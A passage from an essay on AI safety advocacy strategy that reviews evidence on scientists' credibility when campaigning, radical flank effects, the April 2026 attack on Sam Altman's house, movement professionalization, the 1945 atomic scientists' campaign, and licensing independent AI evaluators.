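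Besides ordinary voters, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban, objecting to the loss of their states' powers. Amodei also recalls that he "publicly fought against" it, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Public opposition gave Republican senators a reason to defy their party's leaders, but it came through existing political networks and owed little to AI safety groups. The vote therefore supports having allies more than it supports building a new movement.

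This victory was not secure either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Nearly a year later, Amodei called the question of whether a federal law should override state ones "hotly debated".

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

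A campaign group's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because groups often support candidates who would have won anyway, and a strong year for one party raises the success rate of every group that backed it. But politicians may still conclude that opposing AI safety is risky, and if that changes how they vote, the groups will have had an effect. The first votes in the new Congress will be better evidence of this than the election results.

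### Does campaigning cost scientists their credibility?

AI safety researchers who join a campaign may lose some of the trust that makes their advice valuable. Two American experiments suggest that this risk depends on what they campaign for.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of several Facebook posts attributed to him. One post only described new evidence, while others discussed several policies, called for action in general, or supported a particular policy. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a co-author's article in The Conversation, reports that Wilson was as credible when he called for action, or for cutting emissions from coal power plants, as when he described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he argued for building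 more nuclear plants. Trust in other climate scientists did not noticeably fall in most cases.

None of Wilson's posts mentioned a party or candidate, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested a real endorsement, the journal *Nature*'s support for Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new design.

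The endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and these effects are large for a single short message. When Zhang offered everyone articles about COVID-19 vaccines, 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose only slightly, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

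The two experiments differ in subject, year and kind of messenger, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in results to party politics. Both also measured reactions to one message, not to years of campaigning. Still, they give some support for the view that an AI evaluator can probably testify in favor of mandatory testing without losing much trust, but that her organization should not endorse a Senate candidate. It is harder to say whether she could safely call for a pause in AI development. PauseAI US says a pause is popular, which would make it more like cutting coal emissions, but many people might see it as more like building nuclear plants.

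### Do radicals help moderates?

Protesters who block roads or damage property usually make themselves unpopular, but they may either help or harm more moderate groups (the radical flank effect).

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a group with either peaceful or radical tactics, and then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

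People who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical goals without radical tactics made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Radical tactics reduced support for the groups that used them, which was 2.99 in the animal rights experiment, compared with 3.94 for groups that demonstrated peacefully.

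*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect outside an experiment. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group because the whole country could hear about the protests, so something else in those two weeks might explain part of the change. Simpson worked on both flank studies, and Ostarek and another co-author, Cathy Rogers, also wrote Social Change Lab's paper in favor of an AI movement, so the evidence for a positive effect comes from overlapping researchers.

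A much larger experiment found no benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested 8,001 people in France, who read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the more support fell. Support for a more moderate group did not rise.

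Other studies differ on whether a protest hurts its cause or only the protesters. Nylund and colleagues showed descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but there was no evidence that support for climate action fell, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Those samples were small enough to miss an effect that the French study could detect. Asking people directly doesn't help much either. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive tactics made them less supportive of efforts against climate change, but reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs about climate change.

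On balance, a moderate AI safety group should not count on help from radicals. The positive effects are small, and the largest experiment contradicts them. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that people in their experiments read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely. They expect the benefit to shrink if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

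Radical protest may also help by drawing attention to an issue. In 2021 the group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Its tactics were unpopular, and it concluded that it had failed. But according to Social Change Lab's research, the protests made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups working on it then helped change policy.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

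Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the danger that AI would destroy humanity. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house that was apparently unrelated.

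We can learn little about an attack like this from the flank experiments. The radicals in those experiments belonged to organized groups and mostly blocked roads or damaged property. Here one man was suspected of attacking someone's home, and no organization claimed responsibility. The moderates in the experiments were also described as a separate group, whereas news reports linked the suspect to PauseAI. For readers who had never heard of PauseAI, this was the situation Leicht had warned about.

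Immediately after the attack, people in AI safety generally condemned it, as PauseAI did, but many commenters on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or praised the suspect. Those comments came from people who chose to post, so they don't measure public opinion, and someone can approve of an attack on a rich executive without wanting AI safety laws.

Pro-safety campaign groups did well in November, so the attack did not destroy support for the cause. We can't tell whether they would have done better without it, because we have nothing to compare the result with. Even evidence that such attacks help moderates would not justify an attack that could have killed people.

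Groups can reduce the risk of being blamed for violence by stating their rules against it before anything happens and by removing people who break them. PauseAI's rules could not stop a member of the public from using an open chat server, but they made its condemnation more credible than a policy written afterward would have.

### What paid staff do to a movement

Hiring professionals can also change a movement from within. In 1988 Suzanne Staggenborg tested Piven and Cloward's view that this weakens protest, using the histories of organizations in the American abortion rights movement.

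Staggenborg found that volunteers and independent organizers usually started campaigns and invented new tactics. Professional managers came later and gave the organizations formal rules, regular fundraising and a division of labor. Groups with this structure were better at surviving quiet periods. They also found coalitions easier to maintain, since a paid employee can attend meetings during the working day. The drawback was that they tended to prefer lobbying and other conventional tactics to disruption. But Staggenborg argues, in a passage quoted in Holland (2004), in *Movement Professionalization*, that a formal structure did not necessarily end protest. She also thought that professional managers were likely to care very much about the cause.

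Holland's own case is a citizens' group in Knoxville, Tennessee, that began in 1982 by campaigning for health care for the poor. It wrote to the last hospital resisting a county health plan and threatened to hold a public meeting in the hospital if administrators would not come to one. A newspaper announced the next day that the plan had been approved. When the group received its first grant, its members were so afraid of wasting the money that they left it in the bank for months before hiring an organizer in 1984.

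The group declined after he left. It had no paid staff for almost a year from late 1989, and volunteers kept it alive but could not take on new campaigns. It recovered after hiring another experienced director. Foundations provided most of its money, but its active members were still mainly people directly affected by its issues. Holland interviewed 42 members, but she had served on the group's board, and one local group cannot show what usually happens.

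PauseAI's plan to be ready for a surge of volunteers depends on local groups lasting until the surge comes. Paid staff could keep them going, a strength Staggenborg found in formal organizations. But her findings also suggest that the staff will gradually come to prefer meeting legislators to protesting. A movement that wants its groups to last and still protest could pay people to train volunteers and keep membership lists, while leaving local groups free to choose their own lawful tactics.

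### The atomic scientists go to Washington

Specialists can also campaign without becoming a mass movement. In October 1945, two months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress began considering the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have let military officers help manage atomic energy and severely punished breaches of secrecy.

The bill alarmed many younger Manhattan Project scientists, although J. Robert Oppenheimer and several other famous colleagues supported it at first. Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York had formed local associations, which united in November as a federation that soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to members of Congress and reporters, and gave public talks. They also worked with labor, religious and educational organizations, which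 could reach far more voters than a few thousand scientists could. Their book *One World or None* sold more than 100,000 copies.

The War Department's May–Johnson bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit, since the May–Johnson bill had been moving quickly before they objected. But some senators and officials had their own reasons to limit the army's power, and Truman came to favor civilian control.

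The scientists failed to achieve their larger goal, international control of atomic weapons. Talks at the United Nations broke down because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed. The new law kept strict secrecy rules, and the civilian commission had built hundreds of bombs by 1950. Some scientists also suffered for their politics. In 1948 a congressional committee described the physicist Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon, as one of the weakest links in atomic security.

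The atomic scientists had no license and did not need one, because everyone knew what they had built and Hiroshima had shown that it worked. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have similar inside knowledge, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima has happened with AI. They also still work for the companies they want to slow down, whereas many of the atomic scientists were returning to universities. Their statement was correspondingly mild, asking for the tools to slow down but not for any company to use them yet.

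The atomic scientists are an encouraging example for AI safety of experts influencing a domestic law through public campaigning, but their experience gives little hope that the same methods will produce a treaty between rival countries.

### Keeping research and campaigning apart

AI safety can combine a profession with a movement by giving research and campaigning to separate organizations, with different leaders, staff and funding. American tax law already requires part of this separation, because an ordinary charity may not support political candidates, while a sister organization under different rules may. Researchers then don't have to defend every slogan, and campaigners can make demands without waiting for researchers to agree.

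Leicht's objection about shared donors applies here, because outsiders may not notice the separation. He wrote in 2025 that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracing the funding of AI policy groups and readily dismissed advice they could link to major safety funders. He also thinks AI safety's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had donated to effective altruist causes, turned out to be a fraud, although the scandal had little to do with AI.

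Campaign and research groups cannot answer this objection by using separate names and offices if one foundation funds them both. Campaign groups would need money from members, unions or donors who do not fund research, and research groups would have to publish their funding sources. Even then, opponents could point to friendships and former jobs that link the two. The flank experiments did not test whether people still distinguish two groups after learning that the same donor supports both. A researcher could easily test this by adding a sentence about funding to the descriptions that half the participants read.

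Complete separation has drawbacks, too. Researchers and campaigners who never talk to each other could promote a law that cannot work or write a good one that nobody supports. American public health lost political strength when it drifted away from its allies, while the hackers who influenced Microsoft combined public attacks with private meetings. The British campaign against slavery also combined lobbying lawmakers with growing popular support, and its founders included members of Parliament, lawyers, religious leaders and former slaves.

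A narrower design would professionalize only evaluation and auditing. Amodei's essay proposes something close to this. He wants government agencies, or independent organizations they license, to test frontier models, and companies to give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports both ideas, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else. Under this plan the government would license testing organizations, whereas Sharma would license individual engineers.

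Licensing would make the separation easier for outsiders to see, because anyone could look up which organizations had a license. The rules could bar those organizations from endorsing candidates or taking money from campaign groups, while protecting their right to publish results and testify about them. Zhang's and Kotcher's experiments are a reason to draw the line there. Campaigners could press for the law that creates the licenses and object if a later government tried to weaken it.

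This design depends on evaluators being able to assess models reliably. Lifland expects decisions to block a model to involve contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. For now, his group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check such a limit without deciding how dangerous a model is, and campaigners could explain it in a sentence. But companies would have strong reasons to hide computing power or lobby for a higher limit, so the law would need trained inspectors to detect evasion and voters who still cared about it after the first year.
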